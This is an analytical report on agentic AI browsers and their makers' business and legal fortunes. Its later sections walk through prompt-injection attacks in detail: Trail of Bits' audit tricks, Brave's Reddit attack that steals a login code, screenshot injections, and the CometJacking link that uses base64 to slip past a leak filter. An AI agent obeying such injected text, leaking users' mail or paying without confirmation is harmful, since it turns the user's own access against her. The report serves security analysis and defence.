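Perplexity's published figures suggest strong interest in Comet, but they don't show how many people kept using it. Business Ghana's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser now free* reports that "millions" had joined the waitlist by October 2025, but some of them may never have installed the browser. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost*, Perplexity users asked between 6 and 18 times as many questions on their first day with Comet as they had before. That increase covers only one day and the unusually keen users of the restricted release. Comet also replaces ordinary web search with Perplexity's chatbot, so most of the increase could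 be searches that people would previously have typed into Google.

A better test would be how many people still let the agent act for them each month a year after installing it. Perplexity's published figures for Comet do not measure that. Chrome's total of 3 billion users does not measure it either, because most of them do not subscribe to Google's AI plans and cannot use auto browse.

### The sale of The Browser Company

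The Browser Company stopped being an independent startup less than five months after releasing Dia. On 4 September 2025, Atlassian, which makes software for workplace teams, announced that it would buy the company. Freshfields (2025), the law firm that advised Atlassian, put the price at about $610 million in cash, including The Browser Company's own cash balance. The sale closed on 21 October (Atlassian, 2025), the day OpenAI launched Atlas.

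The $610 million price of The Browser Company gives some reason to doubt that Atlassian was buying a market leader. SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian acquires AI browser developer The Browser Company for $610M* (2025) put the price about $60 million above the company's reported valuation after a $50 million funding round the previous year. That implies an earlier valuation of about $550 million and a gain of roughly 11%. Part of the price also covered cash the company already held. If it still had much of the $50 million, the business itself had gained very little value in the year it built and released Dia.

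The sale may have had more to do with Arc than with Dia. 512 Pixels' *The Browser Company Acquired by Atlassian* quotes a report by The Verge that the talks began about a year before the announcement, after many Atlassian employees had started using Arc. Mike Cannon-Brookes, Atlassian's chief executive, was one of Arc's first users and regularly reported bugs. Dia was not yet on the market when the talks began, so its success cannot have prompted them.

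The sale did give Dia a secure owner and a clearer audience. Atlassian planned to run The Browser Company as an independent entity and make Dia its main browser for work. In March 2026, The Browser Company connected Dia to services including Slack, Notion and the analytics service Amplitude, according to *Dia (web browser)*. These connections are useful to office workers, and they suggest that Dia was by then competing for that group, with no immediate prospect of replacing Chrome for everyone else.

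### Why OpenAI ended Atlas

On 9 July 2026, exactly a year after Comet's launch, OpenAI announced that it was retiring Atlas. The browser would stop working on 9 August, 292 days after its release. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI told users to export their bookmarks before then, because nothing would transfer automatically.

James Sun of OpenAI gave two main reasons for discontinuing Atlas, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. The team had found it much harder to get people to change browsers than to add features to the browser they already used. It had also concluded that making a browser did not make good use of OpenAI's strengths in models and agents. Prompt injection is not among the reasons BGR attributes to him. OpenAI's notice mentions security only to explain why people should not keep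 using a browser that might stop receiving updates.

Sun's first reason supports Paparo's view, which OpenAI was better placed than either startup to disprove. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a survey by the investment firm Wedbush in which 29% of consumers said they regularly used OpenAI's products, compared with 30% for Google's Gemini. Even with that many users, OpenAI could not easily persuade them to switch browsers.

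However, OpenAI never really tested whether most people would switch from Chrome, because Atlas only ever ran on macOS. OpenAI had promised versions for Windows, iPhone and Android, and BGR noted that the restriction to macOS had already put Atlas behind Comet and Chrome. OpenAI's experience is therefore decent evidence that switching is hard for Mac users, but weaker evidence about everyone else.

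The company divided what Atlas did among three products:

- A browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, with several tabs, downloads, account logins and support for password managers.
- An extension for Chrome, which can answer questions about the current page and start longer tasks.
- A cloud browser for agents to use remotely.

Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) argues that this was a change of strategy rather than a failure. OpenAI's plan for a "super app" combining ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent Codex had been public since March. On that reading, OpenAI decided that a browser is a feature of an assistant and doesn't need to be a separate product. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) similarly calls the move a reshuffle, but also places it among OpenAI's efforts to cut "side quests" and catch up with Anthropic,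 which included closing the video app Sora.

Both articles are right that OpenAI kept its agents. They can still use logged-in sessions without Atlas, because the desktop app can sign in to accounts and the extension works in a browser where the user is already signed in. But OpenAI gave up having users in its own browser. Someone who uses the ChatGPT extension is still a Chrome user, and the extension competes with Gemini in a browser that Google controls. OpenAI had wanted more direct access to the user data behind Google's success, so this is a substantial retreat on distribution, even if the technology continues.

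Comet outlasted Atlas, its closest competitor, which suggests that Perplexity was more committed to having its own browser, but this alone doesn't make Perplexity the winner. Perplexity also faced the difficulty Sun described with a less widely used AI service behind it. Its claims about the waitlist and the first day don't include the user numbers needed to judge whether Comet has overcome that difficulty.

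### How Google extended auto browse

While OpenAI was winding down Atlas, Google was extending its agent to more of the people who already had Chrome.

| Date | Where | Who gained auto browse |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2026 | United States | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers using Chrome on Android |
| October 2026 | India | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, on desktop and Android |
| 3 December 2026 | United States and India | Subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan |

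The August date comes from *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026), published on the day of the release. McNeal, writing in December, dates the Android version to May. Google may have announced it or begun a limited release in May, but Sood's same-day report is better evidence for when it reached users across the United States.

Google's advantage is especially clear in India. Hindustan Times cites figures from the measurement firm Statcounter that give Chrome 89.07% of the Indian browser market, with Opera second at 3.93%. Chrome users did not have to install a new browser, but they did have to pay for one that could act for them, since the free panel still could not. Pro subscribers could make up to 20 requests a day for multi-step tasks, and Ultra subscribers up to 200.

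With those limits, Google was still far from giving an agent to all its users. It sells AI Plus in more than 160 countries and territories, but McNeal reports that the December extension covered only two of them. Comet was free worldwide and probably let free users try its agent. In December 2026, Google therefore had far more browser users than Perplexity, but it was uncertain how many people used each company's agent, and more may have used Comet's than Chrome's. If auto browse becomes free, Google can offer it to billions of people with an update, and Perplexity has no comparable way to reach them.

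### Amazon's case over Comet's shopping agent

Perplexity was also the first of the four companies to face a major retailer in court over an agent that shops in users' accounts. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet launched that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to send a distinctive user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. That string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

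Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law, accusing it of covertly entering customers' private accounts. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents don't look at advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

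Comet's users had given its agent permission to enter their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had not. The central question was whose permission mattered. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that the access was unauthorised and granted a preliminary injunction. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she ordered Perplexity to stop entering password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data, and gave it a week to appeal.

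The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that Perplexity's users were the ones who "accessed" Amazon, through Perplexity's agent, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under the federal hacking law. The Indian Express describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally use online platforms. On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon to act against Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

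Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon continued the case by filing an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and now relied more on contract law than on hacking law. This may suit Amazon better because its customers have agreed to conditions of use, which Amazon can try to enforce regardless of who counts as having "accessed" the site.

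Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim could avoid the point Amazon lost on appeal, since the employees were not acting as Amazon customers who had asked Comet to shop for them. By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court had yet decided whether Perplexity was liable.

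Perplexity's legal trouble came partly from being early. It spent more than a year in litigation over a question that no appeals court had answered before. But on the weekend before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Any company whose agent shops on Amazon without permission could meet the same objection, including large companies and later entrants.

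The August ruling may also be Perplexity's clearest effect on its competitors. OpenAI and Google can cite it if a website brings a similar claim against their agents, though they did not pay for the appeal. The ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction and a hacking statute, so it did not settle what a website may forbid in its terms. It also rested on the fact that the assistant depended on the user's direction and worked through her browser. A court might treat an agent in a remote browser differently, because the machine that connects to the website would belong to the agent's maker.

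### The privacy suit of November 2026

Perplexity faced a second lawsuit from its users. On 27 November 2026, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, both from California, filed a proposed class action in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the address of every page they visited after they switched off the setting that controls access to browsing history. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, they attribute this to extensions that Perplexity added on top of Chromium.

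IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* adds that the alleged transfers happened as pages loaded, even when the user had not opened the AI assistant. The transfers allegedly included device and visitor identifiers, which could link one person's visits over time. A full page address can reveal a search term or the subject of an article, and Libiran says he used Comet for banking and to research medical conditions. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the transfers, order Perplexity to delete the data, and award damages, including $5,000 for each violation of California's privacy law.

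No court had ruled on these allegations or certified a class by 30 November, and Perplexity had not yet filed a response. The complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the addresses for advertising, user profiling or model training. Perplexity's privacy notice, updated in October, states that the company records the browsing history of users with synced accounts, depending on their settings. The dispute may therefore depend on what the setting led users to expect.

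It is also unclear whether the suit resulted from launching early. In September 2025, a jury in the same court ordered Google, a long-established company, to pay $425.7 million for allegedly collecting data from millions of people who had switched off a tracking feature. Google has appealed. But an AI browser gives its maker more reason to collect page addresses, because an assistant can be more helpful when it has the user's browsing history. The plaintiffs say that Perplexity collected the addresses for that purpose.

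## How a web page can take control of a browser agent

Indirect prompt injection lets an outsider control someone else's browser. Every maker of an agentic browser has to deal with it, whereas the lawsuits against Perplexity concern the company's own conduct.

Suppose the user who is flying to Lisbon asks her agent to compare hotels near the conference. On one hotel's page, an attacker has posted a guest review that asks AI agents to look in the user's mailbox and pass on what they find. If the agent complies, the attacker gets her mail without learning her password or installing anything on her computer.

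### Why the model cannot separate instructions from content

Before each step, the harness sends the model the user's request, the maker's standing instructions and the content of the page as one sequence of text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that a model has no reliable way to tell which parts of this sequence are instructions and which are data. Screenshots have the same weakness because the model also reads the words in an image.

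A browser maker can put labels around the page's text and train the model to distrust whatever is inside them. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists both measures and says such training reduces known attacks "to some extent". However, the model may still fail to act on the labels.

As Iqbal explains, an ordinary browser's code limits what each element of a page can do, based on the element's type and where it came from. A link can open another page and a form can submit what the user typed, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever its wording. Once an agent's model reads the paragraph, however, the wording can lead the agent to click something, send a message or make a purchase.

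Iqbal tested this by adding attacks to 1,091 real web pages. When the model planned its actions from the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks got through. He then had the harness show the model one element at a time, so that a review, for example, could not influence a decision about a button elsewhere. With this design, 12.8% got through the planning stage, and the harness would still have asked the user before acting on any of them. The design disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks. Iqbal was testing his own design, but the gap is large enough to suggest that giving the model everything in one input causes much of the vulnerability.

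Websites can't stop prompt injection with the filters they already have. These filters remove code from reviews and comments so that visitors can't plant scripts, but a malicious review in plain English contains no code and passes through unchanged. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes injection as an evolving threat that developers cannot permanently "solve".

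### Jailbreaks, phishing and software bugs

The user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection and may never see the attacker's text. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make a model break its maker's rules, for example by persuading a chatbot to explain something it should refuse to. The two can overlap, because an attacker can put jailbreak phrasing in a web page. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang found such phrasing in 43% of the injections they collected (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026).

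An injection can also do harm through requests that look harmless. Opening a mailbox and sending a message are normal tasks for an agent, and they become harmful only when the wrong person requests them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore gives limited protection. Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and found that this sort of training was not a real obstacle.

Phishing, which a person may spot from an odd web address or a badly written message, can also deceive an agent. Iqbal describes an experiment in which researchers built a fake Walmart site and sent Comet there to order an Apple Watch. On some attempts, Comet entered the stored address and card details and paid without checking with the user. The attack didn't need to replace the user's instructions, so a filter that looks for commands hidden in web pages could miss it.

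An injection can succeed even when all the code works as intended. This makes it harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, which is a mistake in the code that programmers can usually correct once they find it. A browser maker can block one route or one wording, but an attacker may find another that works.

Injections can also make ordinary browser bugs more dangerous. Trail of Bits notes that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker who controls the agent could exploit a known flaw to take over the browser completely.

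### The agent as a confused deputy

The same-origin policy doesn't prevent the theft of the user's mail, because it restricts only scripts. The agent opens the mailbox in a separate tab with the user's cookies, so the browser doesn't block it.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Someone has given the program authority, and an outsider who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. Similarly, a visitor without a key could get past a working lock by leaving a note that persuades a receptionist with keys to every office to open the door.

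The attacker needs the deputy because posting content gives the attacker few rights. Anyone can post a review, but doing so doesn't give them access to other people's mail. Nakibly and Babo describe the same arrangement on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with an account can report a bug, and many projects now have AI agents that read the reports.

In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report for Gemini CLI, a Google tool for using Gemini from a command line. The report contained a comment that GitHub does not display to people but an agent receives. Whoever wrote the comment wanted the project's agent to expose an access token, a credential the writer didn't have. Nakibly and Babo did not test the attack on the live project.

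Other browser protections also assume that a person is in control. Browsers wait for a click before allowing some pop-ups, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's name in the address bar. Iqbal points out that these checks rely on the user performing each action and seeing each page, but the user may do neither when an agent is browsing.

An agent that respected origins by trusting only what belongs to the site it is visiting would still trust the hotel review, which is part of the hotel's own page. It would also often trust advertisements and other outside material, because a script from another company can write text into a page, and the browser then treats that text as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. He cites research that found third parties on 92% of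 web pages.

### Trail of Bits' threat model

In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a threat model, a description of what an attacker might do and which boundaries would have to fail. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- **The chat context** holds the conversation and everything the agent has read during it.
- **Third-party servers** run the model, so whatever reaches them has left the user's control.
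- **Browsing origins** are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data.
- **The external network** is the rest of the internet, including sites and documents that attackers control.

An agent's tools move data between these zones. In the model, four kinds of movement become violations when the browser does not control them.

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
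| Injection | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a PDF containing an attacker's instructions |
| Context in | From a browsing origin into the chat | The agent reads the user's private messages |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into a browsing origin | The agent signs the user in to a different account |
| Context out | From the chat to the external network | The agent sends a web request that reveals the user's name |

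Ordinary features depend on most of these movements, so a browser maker that blocked all four would remove most of what makes the agent useful. For example, an agent has to bring outside text into the chat to summarise a PDF, and private data to check a mailbox.

The harm an attack causes depends on which violations it combines. With injection alone, Trail of Bits got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. A similar false claim about a medicine or an investment could hurt someone who relied on it. Adding context out let the testers extract what the user had said in the chat, and adding context in let them take data from another site where the user was signed in.

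A subtler attack combined injection with "reverse context in". When the user asked for a summary of a malicious page, the agent silently signed her in to an account the attacker controlled, where she might enter private information, believing the account was hers.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two old problems in web security. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code into a page on someone else's site, and the browser runs it as if it were the site's own. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious site makes the user's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the user's cookies come with it. Browser and website developers spent years building defences against both, but those defences apply to scripts and requests from web pages, not to agents.

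Some attacks stay within one site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked the agent to summarise her page or her latest message. The agent followed the instructions in the message and revealed contact names or parts of other messages. Isolating sites from each other would not have separated the attacker's text from the private data, because both were on Instagram.

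Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it attacked because their makers declined coordinated disclosure. Its results show that real products had these weaknesses, but not how Comet, Dia, Atlas and Chrome compare.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal private data through an agent only if the agent can read content the attacker influences, access private data, and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities limits the damage but also makes the agent less useful.

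| What the maker removes | What an injection can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Nothing, if the removal is complete | Most of the web, and mail from strangers |
| Access to private data and sign-ins | Mislead her or leak what she typed in the chat | Any task in her accounts |
| Every way to send data or act | Mislead her | Bookings, messages and online forms |

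An attacker who wants the agent to act, for example by placing an unwanted order, does not need it to send private data anywhere. The agent only needs to read the attacker's text and have permission to buy something in the user's account.

The third condition is hard to remove because any web request can carry information. Trail of Bits got data out even when the agent could contact only approved sites. A browser assistant that never clicks anything may therefore still leak private data if it can fetch pages or search the web.

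Removing access to private data is simpler. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, history or stored data. This prevents both "context in" and "reverse context in", so instructions in the hotel review can't make the agent open the user's mailbox. But the agent also can't use any of the user's accounts unless the user signs in again there.

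For the longer term, the firm proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat. The agent could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, but only to the listed origin if there were just one. If there were two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model.

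The Lisbon booking shows how restrictive this rule would be. Once the agent had read the conference dates in the user's mailbox, it could contact only the mail site, not the airline's, so she would have to type in the dates herself. The firm would also allow web search only before any other content had entered the chat, because the results come from many sources. Even with only Instagram on the list, the rule would not fully stop the Instagram attack, because the testers found that stolen data could leave through the site's own chat.

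Makers could instead show users the exact text that goes to the model, including anything invisible on the page. Trail of Bits considers this useful for short content but warns that few people would read a long document carefully before approving it.

### How common injections are on real pages

Khodayari and colleagues carried out the largest measurement with published counts. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 affected pages per million. An agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter an affected page roughly once every three and a half years.

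Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections. The researchers sorted them by apparent aim, and some had more than one. Most were not attempts to steal from anyone.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
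| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site owners placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites, often to interfere with companies that collect web content for AI. Only 220 came from visitors' comments and similar contributions, so an injection in a hotel review, as in the earlier example, would be unusual.

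Many of the injections would probably never reach a browser agent. More than half of the combined total were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. Headers do not appear in screenshots or accessibility trees, the two page formats that browser agents commonly use. About 87% of the injections were invisible to people, either because they were in places like headers or because the page's design hid them.

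Google reached a similar conclusion about motives in April 2026, after searching versions of Common Crawl that each contained 2 to 3 billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to win better treatment in AI search results, and notes to keep AI agents away. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of which looked like experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

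Unit 42 gave a more alarming account in March 2026, arguing that attackers were already using injections in real attacks. It found pages designed to make an agent buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 to someone's account. Attempts at unauthorised payments made up 6.2% of its detections, and attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. The largest group, at 28.6%, only tried to make the AI produce irrelevant output.

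These percentages are hard to interpret because Unit 42 does not say how many detections they represent. The share of injections that tried to get past AI content moderation is also 9.5% in its text but 5.5% in its chart. Another reason for caution is that Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks. The individual cases are still good evidence that people have tried to make agents spend money, though not that any agent did.

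All three surveys covered mainly the public web and could have missed the places where an agentic browser is most exposed. Common Crawl does not contain private mailboxes or direct messages, and it omits most social media. A malicious site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases in text, so they would have missed unfamiliar wording and instructions inside images. They describe their count as a lower bound.

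GitHub gives a better view of deliberate attacks because outsiders there know that a project's agent may read what they write. Nakibly and Babo examined about 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from 2026. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text meant for AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the hidden text came from projects coordinating their own agents. Of the attacks, 56% targeted agents that sorted reports, reviewed code or ran automated checks for the project, and 21% named the agent's tools or output fields, which shows that those attackers had studied their targets.

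Models rarely followed the injections that researchers collected. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of these injections and asked 13 models to summarise the affected pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text, which removes clues that a passage was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Some of the low rates for longer formats are misleading because the page was too long for the model to produce a usable summary. The models had no tools, so the experiment did not test whether an agent would click or buy anything after following an injection.

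Nakibly and Babo gave five newer models simulated tools and replayed the 43 GitHub attacks. Four models carried out none of them. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, carried out 8 (19%) at least in part. Each model could respond only once, so the test could not follow attacks that took several steps.

These results are much lower than the 73.1% of attacks that got past the conventional planner in Iqbal's experiment. The studies used different models and tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Iqbal also designed his attacks for the agent he was testing, while 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found came from 54 stock templates. The low success rates may therefore be due as much to crude attacks as to resistant models.

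## Repair after disclosure at Perplexity and The Browser Company

A prompt injection tailored to one browser can work much better than a stock template, and in 2025 several research teams tailored injections to Comet. Perplexity responded mainly by fixing flaws that outsiders reported after the browser's release. This approach is common in the software industry, but it suits ordinary bugs better than prompt injection, where a fix may stop only the reported attack. The Browser Company gave Dia fewer abilities than Comet and had less to repair.

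### What Perplexity knew before the launch

Perplexity knew about Comet's prompt-injection problem before the browser launched. It hired Trail of Bits to attack the browser's assistant, and the testers were at work in April 2025, three months before the launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes five attacks they built. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

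The testers used four tricks, often in combination. Some pages included their own instructions for summarising them, some were disguised as security checks, and others contained text formatted to look like the assistant's system prompt or a message from the user. In one attack, the page contained instructions to copy the text of a second page, supposedly to prove that the assistant was not abusing the site. The second page redirected to Gmail. The address in the instructions was on the attacker's site, so a filter looking for references to the user's mailbox would have found none.

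Another attack used two pages. The first impersonated the user and gave the assistant permission to share personal information with a certain site, and the second used that permission to ask for the user's email.

One attack, which threatened the assistant with being shut down, worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled three words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Since such small changes can decide whether an attack succeeds, blocking one version may not block another.

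Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But Trail of Bits did not publish its account until 20 February 2026, seven months after the launch. Meanwhile, Perplexity advertised Comet's "enterprise-grade security", which Tom's Hardware compared to bragging about "military-grade encryption". The first customers could not have learned from this advertising that asking for a summary had recently been enough to expose a user's mail.

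### Brave's first report

On 25 July 2025, 16 days after the launch, a researcher at Brave found that summaries could still expose the user's mail. Brave makes a browser of the same name. Its employees Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe a demonstration on the discussion site Reddit. An attacker has left a comment under a post and covered its text with a spoiler tag, which hides words until a reader clicks on them. The user opens the post in Comet and presses the button for a summary. Comet sends part of the page to the model without separating it from her request, and the agent follows the comment's instructions:

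1. It opens her Perplexity account page and reads her email address.
2. It starts a new login with that address, which makes Perplexity email her a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where she is already signed in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker reads the reply and can take over her Perplexity account. She has done nothing since pressing the button.

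In the second step, she was already signed in to Perplexity, so the agent used a slightly different form of the site's address. This address leads to the same service but counts as a separate site, so her existing sign-in did not apply. In the last step, the agent sent the code out through Reddit, the site she had chosen to visit, so a rule against contacting unknown sites would not have stopped it.

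| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave tests again and finds the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the patch works |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After publication | Brave finds that Perplexity has not fully closed the flaw and reports it again |

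Perplexity had a first fix in two days but struggled to make a repair that lasted. Counting the work after the April audit, it had tried three times to stop web pages from using summaries to reach private data, and each time someone found another way. Polley may well be right that the attacks from April no longer worked by July, but Brave's attack used a different page and pretext to reach the same mailbox.

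Brave also mistook the August patch for a complete one. An outside tester can confirm that its own attack now fails, but that doesn't mean all others would.

Brave could benefit from bad publicity for Comet because it was building a similar agent into its own assistant, Leo. It discovered the flaw while comparing other companies' products with its own. There is little reason to doubt the finding, since Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and tried to fix it. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post with the same title as Brave's, suggested that Brave was criticising a weakness its own product might share. He strongly expected that the concept of an agentic browser extension "is fatally flawed and cannot be built safely".

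### Brave's four recommendations

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four measures that they thought could have prevented the attack:

- Separate the user's instructions from the page's text when sending both to the model, and always treat the page's text as untrusted.
- Check every action the model proposes against what the user asked for, and do so independently.
- Ask the user immediately before any sensitive action, such as sending an email, whatever the agent has planned.
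- Isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident, and give the agent no more permissions than the task needs.

Willison objected to the first because he knew of no convincing way to make a model respect the boundary. Sahib replied in an online discussion that Brave knew of CaMeL, a research design that limits how far untrusted content can influence an agent's actions. Willison considers CaMeL a credible approach. Sahib's reply shows that Brave understood the objection, but not that Brave had a working solution.

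The second and third measures don't depend on the model keeping the boundary. A separate check could have flagged opening Gmail as unrelated to summarising a Reddit post, and a request for confirmation could have stopped the agent before it posted the reply. Either could fail, because the check may itself use a model that an attacker can mislead, and users may approve requests without reading them.

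The fourth measure would have been the most dependable against this attack. Summarising a page doesn't require access to the user's mailbox, so a summary tool without that access could not have read the code even if the model had followed the comment's instructions. Atlas's logged-out mode later applied a similar idea. Isolation offers much less protection when a user wants the agent to combine her mail with information from the web, as in the Lisbon booking, because the agent then needs access to both.

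### Instructions in screenshots and links

Brave's next finding involved Comet's screenshot feature, which lets users capture a page and ask a question about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a page with instructions in faint light blue on a yellow background. A person would hardly notice them, but Comet extracted the words from the screenshot and gave them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that examined only the page's ordinary text could miss such an attack.

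Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it 20 days later, on 21 October, compared with 26 days in the first case. Brave's timeline for this flaw lists no reply or fix from Perplexity, so it may still have been unfixed at publication.

The same post helps Perplexity's reputation in one respect, because it shows that other makers had similar trouble. Fellou, another AI browser, sent a page's text to its model when the user simply told the assistant to go to a website, without asking for a summary, and the model could then follow instructions on the page. Brave also found an injection in Opera's Neon and held back the details for a time at Opera's request. Chaikin and Sahib concluded that injection was "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". Brave competes with Perplexity, but it would have had no reason to add that conclusion if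 it only wanted to damage Comet.

LayerX, a browser security company, reported an attack called CometJacking to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. The attack used a link and needed no malicious page. Perplexity lets a web link carry a question, so opening the link starts a conversation with the assistant. LayerX put its own instructions in such a link. When a user opened it, the assistant searched its memory of earlier tasks and any connected services, such as Gmail or Google Calendar, and sent the results to a server LayerX had chosen. One test link copied the messages in a connected email account, and another took calendar invitations.

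Perplexity had a check to stop sensitive data from leaving. LayerX got past it by telling the assistant to first convert the data to base64, a standard and easily reversed way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The check apparently looked for private information only in its original form.

Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". This is hard to reconcile with the attack LayerX described, in which one click on a link was enough to send a user's email to a stranger. The attack could expose only data that the assistant had handled or could reach through a connected service. Valasys Media, a news site, describes the reply as Perplexity's initial response and refers to a patch, so the company may later have changed its assessment.

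Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, used the case to argue that developers have no way to block injection attacks as a class, and that a solution will require new fundamental science. If he is right, repairs after disclosure can reduce the number of working attacks but cannot eliminate them.

The method also depends on the company recognising the flaw. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden instructions that could make Comet display phishing links. Perplexity raised its severity rating for the flaw after publication.

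The security company SquareX reported a hidden interface in Comet that could run commands on the user's computer. This is a different problem from prompt injection, though an injected agent might have made it worse. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports that Perplexity publicly called the research false and said SquareX had sent only a link to a document that Perplexity could not open. SquareX replied that Perplexity had then quietly updated Comet so that the demonstration stopped working.

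### BrowseSafe

By December 2025, Perplexity had begun to build defences meant to stop attacks that had not yet been reported. The best documented is BrowseSafe, a model that looks for prompt injections in web pages. The Decoder links BrowseSafe to Brave's August disclosure, which it says made the severity of the problem clear.

Perplexity built its detector, BrowseSafe, by training Alibaba's open model Qwen3 30B to detect malicious instructions in a page's raw HTML. BrowseSafe checks tool output before the agent can use it. TechDefused quotes Perplexity as calling it "one layer in a broader defence approach", alongside limited default permissions and user confirmation. Evoke Security (2025) adds that Comet asks before sending an email, changing a calendar or placing an order, and tells the user when it detects something suspicious. On paper, Perplexity had adopted Brave's third recommendation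 and moved towards the fourth.

Perplexity also released a set of 14,719 test pages covering 11 types of attack. It argued that older tests relied on simple commands to ignore previous instructions, while attackers on real websites can hide an injection among comments, banners and other clutter.

The usual measure of a detector is its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms:

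```
F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)
```

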